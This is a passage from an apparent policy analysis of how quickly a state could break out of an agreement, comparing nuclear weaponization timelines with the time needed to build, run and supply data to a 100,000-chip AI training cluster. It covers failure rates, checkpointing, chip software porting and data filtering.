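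If the shortage is of tacit knowledge, a country could save a great deal of time by hiring a few people who have built a weapon before. If the problem is management, those people might achieve little, because they would work under the same deadlines and fears as everyone else. Pakistan's experience gives some support to the tacit knowledge explanation, since foreign help with the design seems to have been useful. Iraq's experience supports the management explanation, although bombing and sanctions make it hard to tell how much of its failure was self-inflicted.

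### Preparation is harder to see than enrichment

A long weaponization stage gives other countries time to respond only if it starts after they have noticed the breakout. South Africa and the Manhattan Project did most of the weaponization work before their uranium was ready. A country could do the same and leave enrichment until last, just as an AI developer could prepare software and data before it has all its chips. For Iran in early 2025, such preparation could have shortened the visible part of the path from several months to the final work on the core plus the week or less needed for enrichment.

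Outsiders would have trouble ruling this out. Design work needs offices and computers, and early assembly work in Iran would need only small, nondescript buildings, according to FDD. Enrichment, by contrast, needs specialised plants and equipment, and under normal inspections the IAEA measures the uranium that goes in and comes out. Levite and Dalton note that the IAEA's non-proliferation mandate covers only fissile materials and related activities, and that no international body has a formal mandate to assess weaponization. Analysts concentrate on uranium partly because it is the easiest ingredient to observe and count.

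National intelligence agencies fill some of the gap. The Congressional Research Service cites a US assessment that Iran halted its weapons programme in late 2003, and US officials and the IAEA agree that the programme had aimed at an implosion weapon for the Shahab-3 missile. So outsiders can learn a good deal about weapons work, but much of the public detail about Iran's programme came from documents that surfaced after it had stopped. In August 2024, a spokesperson for the US Director of National Intelligence expressed confidence that the agencies could detect an Iranian effort to build a bomb, but there is no public record from which to check how early they would detect it.

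Countries can hide enrichment as well. US officials once judged that Iran was more likely to make bomb material at a secret site than at a declared one, but the one-year breakout estimate under the 2015 deal assumed declared sites. Iran told the IAEA in 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan but has never let inspectors in, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

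Good inspections would still detect the uranium being moved, but perhaps too late to prevent a bomb. FDD estimates that a bomb could be finished two months after the move, which would leave little time for negotiation, and other states might be unable to stop the work once the material was deep underground. A policymaker who adds a full year for weaponization to a breakout estimate is therefore assuming that the country has not yet started the work that needs no uranium.

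## How hard is it to keep a large cluster running?

The 145-day estimate for the baseline run assumes a finished cluster that never breaks down. A state with uninstalled chips has to house, power, cool and connect them before it can start the run, and then keep the run going through frequent faults. On 100,000 chips, a fault stops the run at least about once an hour. Experienced developers lose only a few percent of their time to faults on clusters of up to about 32,000 chips, but Meta calculates that ordinary restarts would waste more than half the time of a run on 100,000.

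### From crates to a cluster

AI chips usually come in servers, often eight to a server. To run them, a developer needs a building, a power supply, cooling, a fast network and storage that can feed them data. By September 2025, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had a capacity of about 300 megawatts and held roughly 230,000 chips, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. Nearly all the electricity a site like this uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove as fast as the chips produce it.

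The network gets harder to build as the cluster grows. A cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably spans several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper by Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues. On Meta's network, the delay between chips is 30 times as long when they are in different buildings as when they are in the same rack. Engineers therefore have to divide the work so that the chips that exchange data most often are close together.

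xAI's 122 days for its first 100,000 chips is a useful lower limit on construction time, although the figure flatters the company. Nvidia (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, reports that training began only 19 days after the first rack arrived, so most of the time must have gone on preparing the site. xAI didn't have to put up a building, because it used a former appliance factory, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. The starting date is also unclear. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI chose the site only in June 2024, about a month after a 122-day count ending that September would have begun. Nvidia puts the usual time for such a system at "many months to years", which fits Epoch AI's estimate of one to two years. A state starting from crates should therefore expect construction to add four months at best, and probably over a year.

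A cluster can pass small tests and still fail at full size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 servers, where the developer Upstage trained a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. Tests on two to four servers showed no major problem. When 60 servers started together, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, because their many requests for small, scattered pieces of data overwhelmed the storage system. Engineers eventually cut the time to under eight minutes by splitting the data files differently and adjusting the storage.

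According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models trained in Barcelona, using a brand-new cluster made faulty chips more likely and forced the team to stop for maintenance and performance tests.

### Why one broken chip stops the run

Large models are usually trained in synchronized steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data or its part of the model, and then the chips exchange results. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so if one fails, the rest have to wait for it. Salpekar and colleagues describe training on 100,000 chips in which a step takes about 20 seconds on average.

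Finding that chip can be difficult because every machine appears to stop at once. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, in which one defective chip froze all the machines almost simultaneously, without an error message. The software timed out after ten minutes without indicating which machine was at fault. ByteDance's engineers reproduced the problem only after training a small model on several machines for more than six hours.

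Developers limit the damage by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. After a failure, they replace the faulty server, reconnect the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat any steps completed since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but may interrupt training more often. Suppose that saving takes time $\delta$, checkpoints are $T$ apart and failures are $M$ apart on average. A failure typically comes halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is about

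$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M},$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$.

For most of the South Korean run, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds and failures were 56 hours apart, so the best interval between checkpoints was about 45 minutes. The team saved every two hours and 13 minutes but still lost only 2.2 percent of its time. A larger cluster would lose much more because it fails more often. If failures came every 50 minutes and saving still took 18 seconds, the cluster would lose at least 11 percent of its time, even with a checkpoint every five and a half minutes.

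ByteDance avoids most of this loss by copying the training state to other machines' memory in the background. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's system can save a checkpoint after every step while slowing training by less than 1 percent. The system also checks the hardware continuously and detects most network and chip faults within 30 seconds, whereas standard software waits about ten minutes before flagging a machine as unresponsive. When the system can't identify the faulty machine, it may remove a group of eight, even though six or seven of them are probably healthy.

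Spare machines save more time because the developer doesn't have to request new ones during a stoppage. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare servers for the 60 in use and having hardware problems almost every week. ByteDance needs only four spares for a job on 1,024 machines.

Restarting also takes longer on a bigger cluster, since more chips have to reconnect. Reconnecting can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 chips, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). Meta's customised software does it in about 200 seconds with 98,000 chips. The two setups may differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests good software matters more than the number of chips.

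### How often clusters fail

The best-known published failure record is Meta's, for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training run stopped 466 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still made progress more than 90 percent of the time.

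Meta's newer record, from Salpekar and colleagues, covers a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips. The job was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, which is about once every two and a half hours across the whole job. Its availability was 95 to 97 percent.

To compare these runs with smaller ones, we convert them all to the same rate, assuming eight chips per server. The table also includes Meta's OPT-175B, an older model covered in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), and Meta's figure for 1,024-chip jobs, which *TrainMover* (2024) cites.

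| Training job | Chips in use | Reported failures | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | Over 23 |
| Meta's 1,024-chip jobs | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 24 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 |
| South Korean cluster | 480 | One every 56 hours | 7.1 |
| Meta's newer job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.3 |

These sources don't all count failures the same way, and the chips differ, so small differences between their figures mean little. But a tenfold difference is hard to explain by counting alone. Salpekar and colleagues partly explain Meta's improvement. Faulty processing on the chips used to be the most common cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and quickly removed malfunctioning chips.

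The South Korean team's failure rate was about three times as high as Meta's, but this hardly mattered at that cluster size. Training jobs occupied the cluster about 96.6 percent of the time. Some of that time went on loading data, repeating lost work and failed restarts, so true availability was probably a little over 90 percent. The team could not run 100,000 chips the same way, because at its failure rate the cluster would stop about every 16 minutes. It would almost never reach the next checkpoint, so it would make hardly any progress.

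### How much longer the run takes

A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers. At Meta's newer rate, about 29 of them would interrupt the run each day, or one every 50 minutes. If each interruption costs $c$ minutes and the run makes progress for $m$ minutes between interruptions, the baseline run takes

$$145 \times \left(1 + \frac{c}{m}\right)\ \text{days}.$$

If each failure loses 10 minutes, the run lengthens to 174 days, and if each loses an hour, it lengthens to 319 days. An hour is realistic, since the average failure in the South Korean cluster destroyed about an hour of work, and the typical restart then took 31 minutes just to load the checkpoint and data.

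The true failure rate at this size may be higher. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes, but they call this an estimate in one place and production data in another. That is nearly three times the rate we get by scaling up their record for 32,000 chips. Larger clusters may have extra faults, such as in the links between buildings, but the difference is unexplained. Lablup cites a separate estimate of one failure every 30 minutes.

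| Progress between failures | 10 minutes lost each time | 1 hour lost each time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 174 days | 319 days |
| 30 minutes | 193 days | 435 days |
| 18 minutes | 226 days | 628 days |

Salpekar and colleagues use a more pessimistic calculation, in which the 18 minutes include recovery time. Meta's fastest ordinary restart takes up to 10 minutes on a cluster this size, which leaves 8 minutes of progress in every 18. Availability falls to 44 percent, and the baseline run takes 326 days. Even this may be optimistic, because their breakdown of the 10 minutes does not include repeating the work done since the last checkpoint.

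Their solution is to divide the cluster into 12 groups so that the chips no longer all have to work in step. Each group holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. If a server fails, its group drops out for repairs while the other 11 continue. In a test on 98,000 H100s, this cut the time the whole cluster was stopped from 10 minutes to 3, which by their calculation raises availability to 80 percent. At that availability, the baseline run would take 181 days.

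Meta ran the full-size test only once and briefly, so the 80 percent is projected rather than measured over a whole run. The method could also harm the model, since the amount of data in each step changes whenever a group drops out. Smaller models trained on 256 chips ended up about as good as usual, but Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that this might not hold at full size. But they also found two avoidable 45-second delays in the test, and expect to halve the stoppage again.

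Breakdowns slow training much less when a developer has few chips. With 10,000 chips, failures at Meta's newer rate would come about eight hours apart, so losing an hour each time would add only 12 percent, extending a four-year run to about four and a half years. With a million chips, there would be a failure about every five minutes. If each failure required a 10-minute restart, the two-week run would take at least six weeks, and in practice much longer because other servers would fail during the restarts. A developer with that many chips would have to use a method like Meta's or divide them between several runs. Estimates based on chip counts alone are therefore most misleading for states with the largest stocks, although six weeks would still leave little time to respond.

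### Chips that give wrong answers

Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong results without triggering an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It can come from manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, from ageing, or from circuits that are slightly too slow and fail only at certain temperatures or voltages. Because the chips combine their results at every step, a wrong number from one chip can spread through the whole model.

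These errors are rare, but they occur regularly in large runs. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of Llama 3 training. The paper also describes 7,664 small training runs with simulated chip faults. Models usually recovered from occasional errors, but errors in certain parts of a chip could ruin a run even at moderate frequency.

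Meta's job on 32,000 chips had 37 interruptions from silent corruption and related numerical errors. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, they found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, had suddenly become enormous. They identified the server holding those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta now also runs the same calculation repeatedly on a suspect server and checks whether the answers match.

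Standard tests miss many bad chips. Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of them at ByteDance, according to Wan and colleagues. In one case, they needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. A developer who doesn't notice that bad chips are corrupting a training run may have to go back to a much older checkpoint or, at worst, finish with a damaged model.

Slowdowns and failures are also often concentrated in a few machines. On the South Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a training job, usually because operators suspected a problem with it. A developer has to run the machines to learn which ones to avoid, so even an experienced team would need some time to make a new cluster reliable.

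### Can a newcomer buy the skill?

Much of the necessary knowledge is published. Meta and ByteDance have explained in detail how their systems find faults, save checkpoints and restart. Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance system whose main components total roughly 40,000 lines of code, a modest project for a good software team. Deng and colleagues list nine other tools for tracing these faults, including some from Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, though most can't analyse a large cluster in real time. A newcomer would still have to adapt the published designs, because ByteDance's system relies on the company's own scheduling software, and diagnostic tools are often immature for new types of chip.

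ByteDance has also automated most of the routine work. It achieved up to 97 percent availability over three months on 9,600 chips. In that run and another on the same cluster, software handled most failures by removing the suspect machines and restarting. Engineers still sped up training by improving the code during both runs, and utilisation rose to 1.25 times its starting level in one and 1.58 times in the other. A newcomer without such engineers would probably train more slowly and have more breakdowns.

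Automatic restarts work less well when nobody has fixed the cause of the failure. In the South Korean cluster, repeated automatic restarts resumed training in only four of 12 cases, and one job failed 30 times in a row. Most of the unsuccessful cases came from software or network problems that a restart could not fix. In another case, restarts failed for hours because replacement hardware lacked a valid software licence.

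Companies sell much of the remaining help. Five companies ran the South Korean cluster together. SK Telecom operated the cloud service, Upstage developed the model, Lablup provided the management software, Nvidia supplied the chips, and VAST Data supplied the storage. Engineers from several of these companies had to compare records before they could explain the eight-hour delay in loading data. Nvidia says it built Colossus jointly with xAI. A newcomer that can hire such suppliers needs far fewer experts of its own, at least for a cluster of hundreds of chips.

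A state that broke an agreement could lose this support if suppliers' governments ordered them to withdraw, and a state working in secret might not want foreign engineers on site. Either state could prepare by having suppliers train its own staff while the cluster was still doing permitted work. It could also rehearse a large run without using AI chips. Meta simulated a 100,000-chip run on ordinary processors and found that a program for checking which groups were healthy took 9 seconds. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the program later ran just as fast on that cluster. The simulation could not reveal faults in the chips or in the code that runs on them.

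Practice on a smaller cluster also helps. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that lost a lot of work to failures in one large run. A month later, the team trained a 123-billion-parameter model, this time saving checkpoints more often and saving progress before stopping a job, and the run was noticeably more stable. A state allowed to keep even a few thousand chips for civilian use could therefore learn many of the routines before a breakout, but it wouldn't encounter the problems specific to 100,000 chips until the breakout began.

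## Does the software depend on the chip?

A cluster also needs software that divides the training work among its chips. A state with Nvidia chips can download almost all of it for free. Other chips have equivalent software, but it is usually less mature, so a state using them would need months to adapt and test its code before the main run. The run would probably take longer too. At the best utilisation published for Huawei's Ascend chips, the 145-day baseline run would take 169 to 193 days, and with untuned software it could take well over a year.

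### From the driver to the training code

The software stack is the set of programs between the chip and the training code. The driver, at the bottom, lets the operating system send work to the chip. Compute kernels, the next layer up, are small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A communication library moves results between chips and combines them. The framework turns a researcher's description of a model into a sequence of kernels. Parallelism code assigns parts of the model and the data to particular chips.

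| Layer | Nvidia chips | Huawei Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Nvidia driver (partly open source) | Ascend driver |
| Compute kernels | CUDA and its libraries (mostly closed, but free) | CANN |
| Communication library | NCCL (open source) | HCCL |
| Framework | PyTorch (open source) | PyTorch through an adapter, or MindSpore (open source) |
| Parallelism code | Megatron-LM (open source) | HyperParallel, for MindSpore |

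A newcomer with Nvidia chips can download everything in the middle column, and can read and change the open-source parts. It would still lack the private improvements that leading developers make to their own versions.

Those improvements matter because a good kernel can be several times as fast as a mediocre one. Engineers often "fuse" several operations into one kernel so that the chip doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. *cmHC* (2026) reports that a fused kernel tested on an Ascend 910C server ran more than four times as fast as the same calculation built from MindSpore's standard operations. The kernel covers only a small part of a model, so the whole run would speed up much less.

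### Splitting a model across chips

Large models don't fit on one chip. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. An Ascend 910C processor has 64 gigabytes of memory, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from a research institute in Shenzhen. The weights alone would fill 50 of these processors. Training needs several times as much memory, because the software stores other numbers alongside each weight.

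Suppose a developer wants to train a model with four layers on four chips, using 64 documents per step. With data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes 16 documents. The chips then average their corrections to the weights so that the copies stay identical. This is simple, but it works only if the whole model fits on each chip.

With tensor parallelism, each chip holds a quarter of every layer, and all four work on the same documents. They have to combine their partial results within each layer, so they need very fast connections. Developers therefore usually keep the chips in the same server or rack.

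With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds one whole layer and passes its results to the next chip. The chips exchange less data, but each is idle for part of every step. The work passes forward from the first chip to the last to make predictions, then backward from the last to the first to calculate the corrections. The last chip therefore waits at the start and end of the step, and the first chip waits in the middle. If the developer divides the documents into $m$ equal batches and the model into $p$ stages, each chip is idle for a share of the time equal to

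$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}.$$

With four stages, that is 43 percent for four batches and 16 percent for 16 batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 15 to 25 percent as typical for four stages.

Developers combine these methods. Huawei split its 718-billion-weight Pangu Ultra MoE model into 16 pipeline stages, with 8 chips sharing the layers in each stage, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). That makes 128 chips per group, so the cluster of about 6,000 chips had room for about 47 groups working on different data.

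The best way to split a model among chips depends on their memory and connections. On the Ascend 910C, the Shenzhen team at first had to divide each layer among four chips because memory was limited, and communication took up 52 percent of the chips' measured working time. The team later managed to divide some layers between only two chips. AMD's MI350X has 1.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's B200, so a developer can split a model into fewer parts. A configuration copied from Nvidia chips may therefore work on another chip but run slowly.

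### Moving from Nvidia to AMD

The best evidence on switching chips comes from Meta, which uses both Nvidia and AMD. AMD provides tools that translate CUDA code to run on its chips, and AI agents at Meta now fix many of the errors that remain. But translated code that works can still be slow. For example, Nvidia chips process threads in groups of 32 and AMD chips in groups of 64, so kernels written for groups of 32 waste some of an AMD chip's capacity.

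Zhang, Rahman and colleagues report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) that Meta's engineers made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with the directly translated version. Across ten of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, the AMD chips averaged 101 percent of the speed of Nvidia's B200. The comparison slightly favours AMD, because Meta ran its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000.

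Meta's recommendation models train on at most about 128 chips, and the result may not carry over to large language models. Some automatically generated kernels for language models were still 30 percent slower on AMD chips. Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 AMD chips, but Zhang and colleagues leave those results for a later paper.

Meta first used AMD chips in 2024, only to run finished models, and reported large-scale training on them in October 2026. Meta was presumably waiting for better chips during part of that gap, so the software work alone probably required less than two years. But Meta also had some of the world's most experienced engineers and direct help from AMD, whose staff co-authored the paper.

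Frontier models can be trained without Nvidia chips. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of its own TPUs, with 8,960 chips in each group, and the run made useful progress 93 percent of the time, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). But Google has designed both the chips and their software for several generations.

### Training on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Chinese regulators had encouraged it to switch from Nvidia after it released its previous model, R1, that January, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

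TechNode's earlier article *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) attributes R2's delay to a shortage of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and to the chief executive's dissatisfaction with the model. This explanation and the one involving Huawei's chips could both be true, but having both makes it harder to say how much of the delay came from Huawei's chips.

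Huawei had already announced success with its own model. In May 2025, *Pangu Ultra MoE* reported 30.0 percent utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 before tuning. If that is accurate, Huawei could train a large model on its own chips, and DeepSeek's trouble probably came from immature software or inexperience with it.

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has since reported larger runs. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained entirely on Ascend chips. The largest has 1.1 trillion weights and was trained on 8,192 chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026) describes pre-training a 285-billion-weight model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The Shenzhen institute's July 2026 report claims 34.2 percent utilisation for further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than for pre-training a new model.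 The city's government said the work used about 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has trained an image generator, GLM-Image, on Chinese chips, but that is weak evidence about training a frontier language model.

All these figures come from Huawei, its partners or the developers. Huawei employees co-authored the TeleChat3 report. Outsiders can test a model whose weights are public, but they can't tell from the weights which chips trained it or how efficiently.

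Other evidence suggests that leading Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training. As of June 2026, no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*). That September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips to run its models but still relied largely on Nvidia chips to train them. This may be changing, as Alibaba said in November that it was training its next models on chips from its own subsidiary, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*.

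The published Ascend runs are also far smaller than the baseline. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, has about 32 percent more processing power than the Ascend 910C. A cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs therefore has about as much processing power as 6,200 H100s. At 30 percent utilisation, it would take more than eight years to complete the baseline run.

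Larger Ascend clusters may have problems that did not appear in these runs. China Telecom found that preventing background tasks from interrupting the training software raised speed by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips but by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192.

### How much longer the run takes

The table applies published utilisation figures to the baseline run, with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s and no breakdowns.

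| Source of the figure | Utilisation | Baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| Common assumption | 40% | 145 days |
| *SLAI T-Rex*, after tuning | 34.2% | 169 days |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE*, after tuning | 30.0% | 193 days |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE*, before tuning | 18.9% | 306 days |
| *SLAI T-Rex*, with the open-source recipe | 11.7% | 496 days |

The last row is closest to what a newcomer would get by downloading software for Ascend chips and using it unchanged, although the figure comes from one unusually complex model. Because 100,000 Ascend 910Cs have a lower total peak speed than 100,000 H100s, even the 193-day run would take about 255 days on the Ascend chips.

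Utilisation can be low on Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300, and at that rate the baseline run would take 276 days. Teams count useful operations differently and train different models, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the chip. But they suggest that good tuning matters at least as much as the brand of chip.

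A developer has to decide how much tuning to do before starting. Raising utilisation from 18.9 to 30 percent saves 113 days on the baseline run, so tuning first is worthwhile only if it delays the start by less than that. Engineers can also improve kernels and communication during the run, as ByteDance did. But they can't easily change the shape of the model halfway through, so they have to choose it before the main run. China Telecom chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones because the Ascend 910C is good at large matrix calculations, and this made training about 10 percent faster.

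### Porting and debugging before the run

New software can also give wrong results without crashing. Liu and colleagues describe a project on thousands of chips in which the model's error during training differed substantially between two types of hardware. When the engineers gave both systems the same model and data, the first predictions matched, but the later corrections to the weights did not. They traced the problem to a difference in how the frameworks applied weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large, and fixed it before the official run began.

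China Telecom's engineers find such faults by starting with a tiny model on one chip and comparing its results with those from a trusted system. They then add chips, enlarge the model and use more kinds of parallelism until the results differ. A newcomer can do the same, but it needs a trusted system and people who can interpret the differences.

None of these cases shows exactly how long porting takes. DeepSeek's reported attempt began after January 2025 and had failed by mid-August, so it lost at most about seven months. A few months to a year seems a reasonable allowance for an experienced or near-frontier developer moving to a new type of chip. A newcomer may need longer, though it would have no old code to convert. Developers can do much of this work on a small cluster while builders finish the large one, so it may add little to the total wait.

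Porting time, like other preparation time, matters most for large stocks of chips. With computing power equal to a million H100s, 11.7 percent utilisation would add five weeks to the two-week baseline run, far less than a six-month port would add. With the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, the same utilisation would add nearly ten years.

### Mixed stocks

A state with several types of chip may not be able to combine them in one training run. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei each supply their own communication library (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, *MCCL*, 2026), so the state would need extra software to pass results between different makers' chips. Synchronized training also makes faster chips wait for slower ones.

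Suppose a state has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 Ascend 910Cs. The H100s alone would finish the baseline run in 289 days at 40 percent utilisation. If the state added the Ascend chips and gave every chip the same amount of work, the cluster would run at the Ascend chips' pace. At 30 percent utilisation for those chips, the run would take 255 days, only five weeks less. If the state gave the H100s more data so that both types finished each step together, the run could take as little as 185 days, not counting time lost to communication between the two.

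It would be simpler to give each type of chip a different job. Meta runs separate models on its different chips, and DeepSeek trains on Nvidia chips but runs many of its models on Chinese ones. A state could use its second-best chips for experiments, or to generate the practice attempts needed for post-training. China Telecom already generates these attempts on a separate group of chips from those that update the model. An inspector who adds up all the chips in a mixed stock may therefore underestimate how long the main training run would take, even if every chip is useful for something.

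### Losing the vendor's support

Sanctions could cut a state off from updates and expert help, but there is little direct evidence of how much this would slow a large training run. Software the state had already downloaded would generally keep working. Its engineers could repair the open-source layers themselves but would have much more trouble fixing faults in the driver or closed libraries. Software that needs a valid licence is another risk, as the hours of failed restarts on the South Korean cluster showed.

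Some developers in China use smuggled Nvidia chips, presumably without normal support from the company. The Straits Times describes the quantities of the most advanced chips as modest, so this shows that people find such chips worth having, but not that they can run a huge cluster without help.

Support probably matters more for less mature chips. IFP, a US think tank, describes Huawei's software as "prone to malfunction and hard to fix", especially on large clusters. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports problems even with running finished models, which is easier than training them. The version of a popular program for Huawei's Ascend chips has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and these vary from one release to the next. Meta's AMD chips also became more reliable with work, and their rate of training failures has more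 than halved from its peak. A state that lost support early on would have to find and fix such problems alone, but one with a well-tested Nvidia cluster could probably complete a run of a few months with the software it already had.

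## Can the training data be assembled quickly?

A newcomer can download tens of trillions of words of web text for pre-training within weeks. Good post-training material is harder to find, because leading developers keep their best examples and practice tasks private. But little of this work requires a large cluster, so a state that plans ahead can finish most of it before its chips arrive.

### From web pages to tokens

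Most pre-training text comes from the web. Crawlers collect it by following links and saving the pages they find. Few developers need to run their own crawler, because the non-profit Common Crawl regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, turned these copies into training data and tested each step on small models. They first extracted the text, discarding menus and formatting code. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, small models trained on text from good extraction software scored about 24, against 21 for models trained on the text files that Common Crawl supplies.

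The next step is to remove foreign-language pages, spam and repetitive text with simple rules. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that an English filter alone keeps 28 percent of the text, and the full set of rules keeps 13 percent. Removing duplicates and keeping only the pages that a quality classifier ranks highest cuts this to about 2 percent.

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort documents, here into good and bad. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples. The good examples that worked best were answers from a set of AI-written instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Wikipedia articles worked less well, which few people would have guessed without testing.

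The developer then mixes the web text with other sources. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model from a German consortium. In the model's first training phase, about half the mixture was English web text, 15 percent was code and 7 percent was German text. Finally, a program splits the text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and replaces each token with a number.

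These steps can all run on ordinary processors. The 240 trillion tokens of text that Li and colleagues extracted take up 370 terabytes when compressed, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could download them in three and a half days. Starting from the raw pages takes longer. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a collection that researchers extracted from 4.5 petabytes of web archives, and the same connection would need six weeks to download those archives.

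Developers sometimes discover mistakes in the data only after training has begun. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's engineers found during a run that their classifiers were giving high scores to translated adverts and small talk. They later removed about 11 percent of the dataset, but this improved results only slightly.

### How much is good filtering worth?

Li and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-weight model once on their own dataset and once on FineWeb-Edu, an existing collection of educational web pages. Both runs used 280 billion tokens, and therefore the same compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 percent, the model scored 37 percent when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 51 percent when trained on their dataset. With their dataset, it needed only half as many tokens to reach 38 percent. Better filtering therefore helped this small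 model at least as much as doubling the compute would have.

A newcomer with poor data might need to train for twice as long, but it can avoid much of that risk by starting from published work, such as the dataset and code that Li and colleagues released. Testing alternatives also takes little compute, because datasets that work well for small models usually work well for larger ones. A trial with a 1.4-billion-weight model takes 240 H100-hours. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, and 100,000 H100s could have finished them in about 30 hours even if every one had used their largest standard model size.

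Strict filtering may also matter less in a frontier run. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models, trained for long enough, learned more from the unfiltered crawl than from any of five filtered versions. They estimate that this could happen for the whole 240-trillion-token crawl at about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the compute of the baseline run. That is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

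Some filtering should therefore still help at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though probably less than small experiments suggest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of text to keep rises with compute. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, it predicts that the best share is the top 10 percent of one cleaned web collection and the top 30 percent of another. A developer who copied a strict filter from a small experiment might throw away useful text.

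### How much text does a frontier run need?

Training takes about 6 FLOPs for each weight and each token. If $C$ is the training compute, $D$ the number of tokens and $r$ the number of tokens per weight, the model has $D/r$ weights, so

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{r} \times D, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}.$$

A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight. If all the compute went into pre-training, the baseline run would need about 41 trillion tokens, and a run with ten times the compute would need 129 trillion. The first figure is not far above current practice. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek assembled more than 32 trillion tokens for its V4 models.

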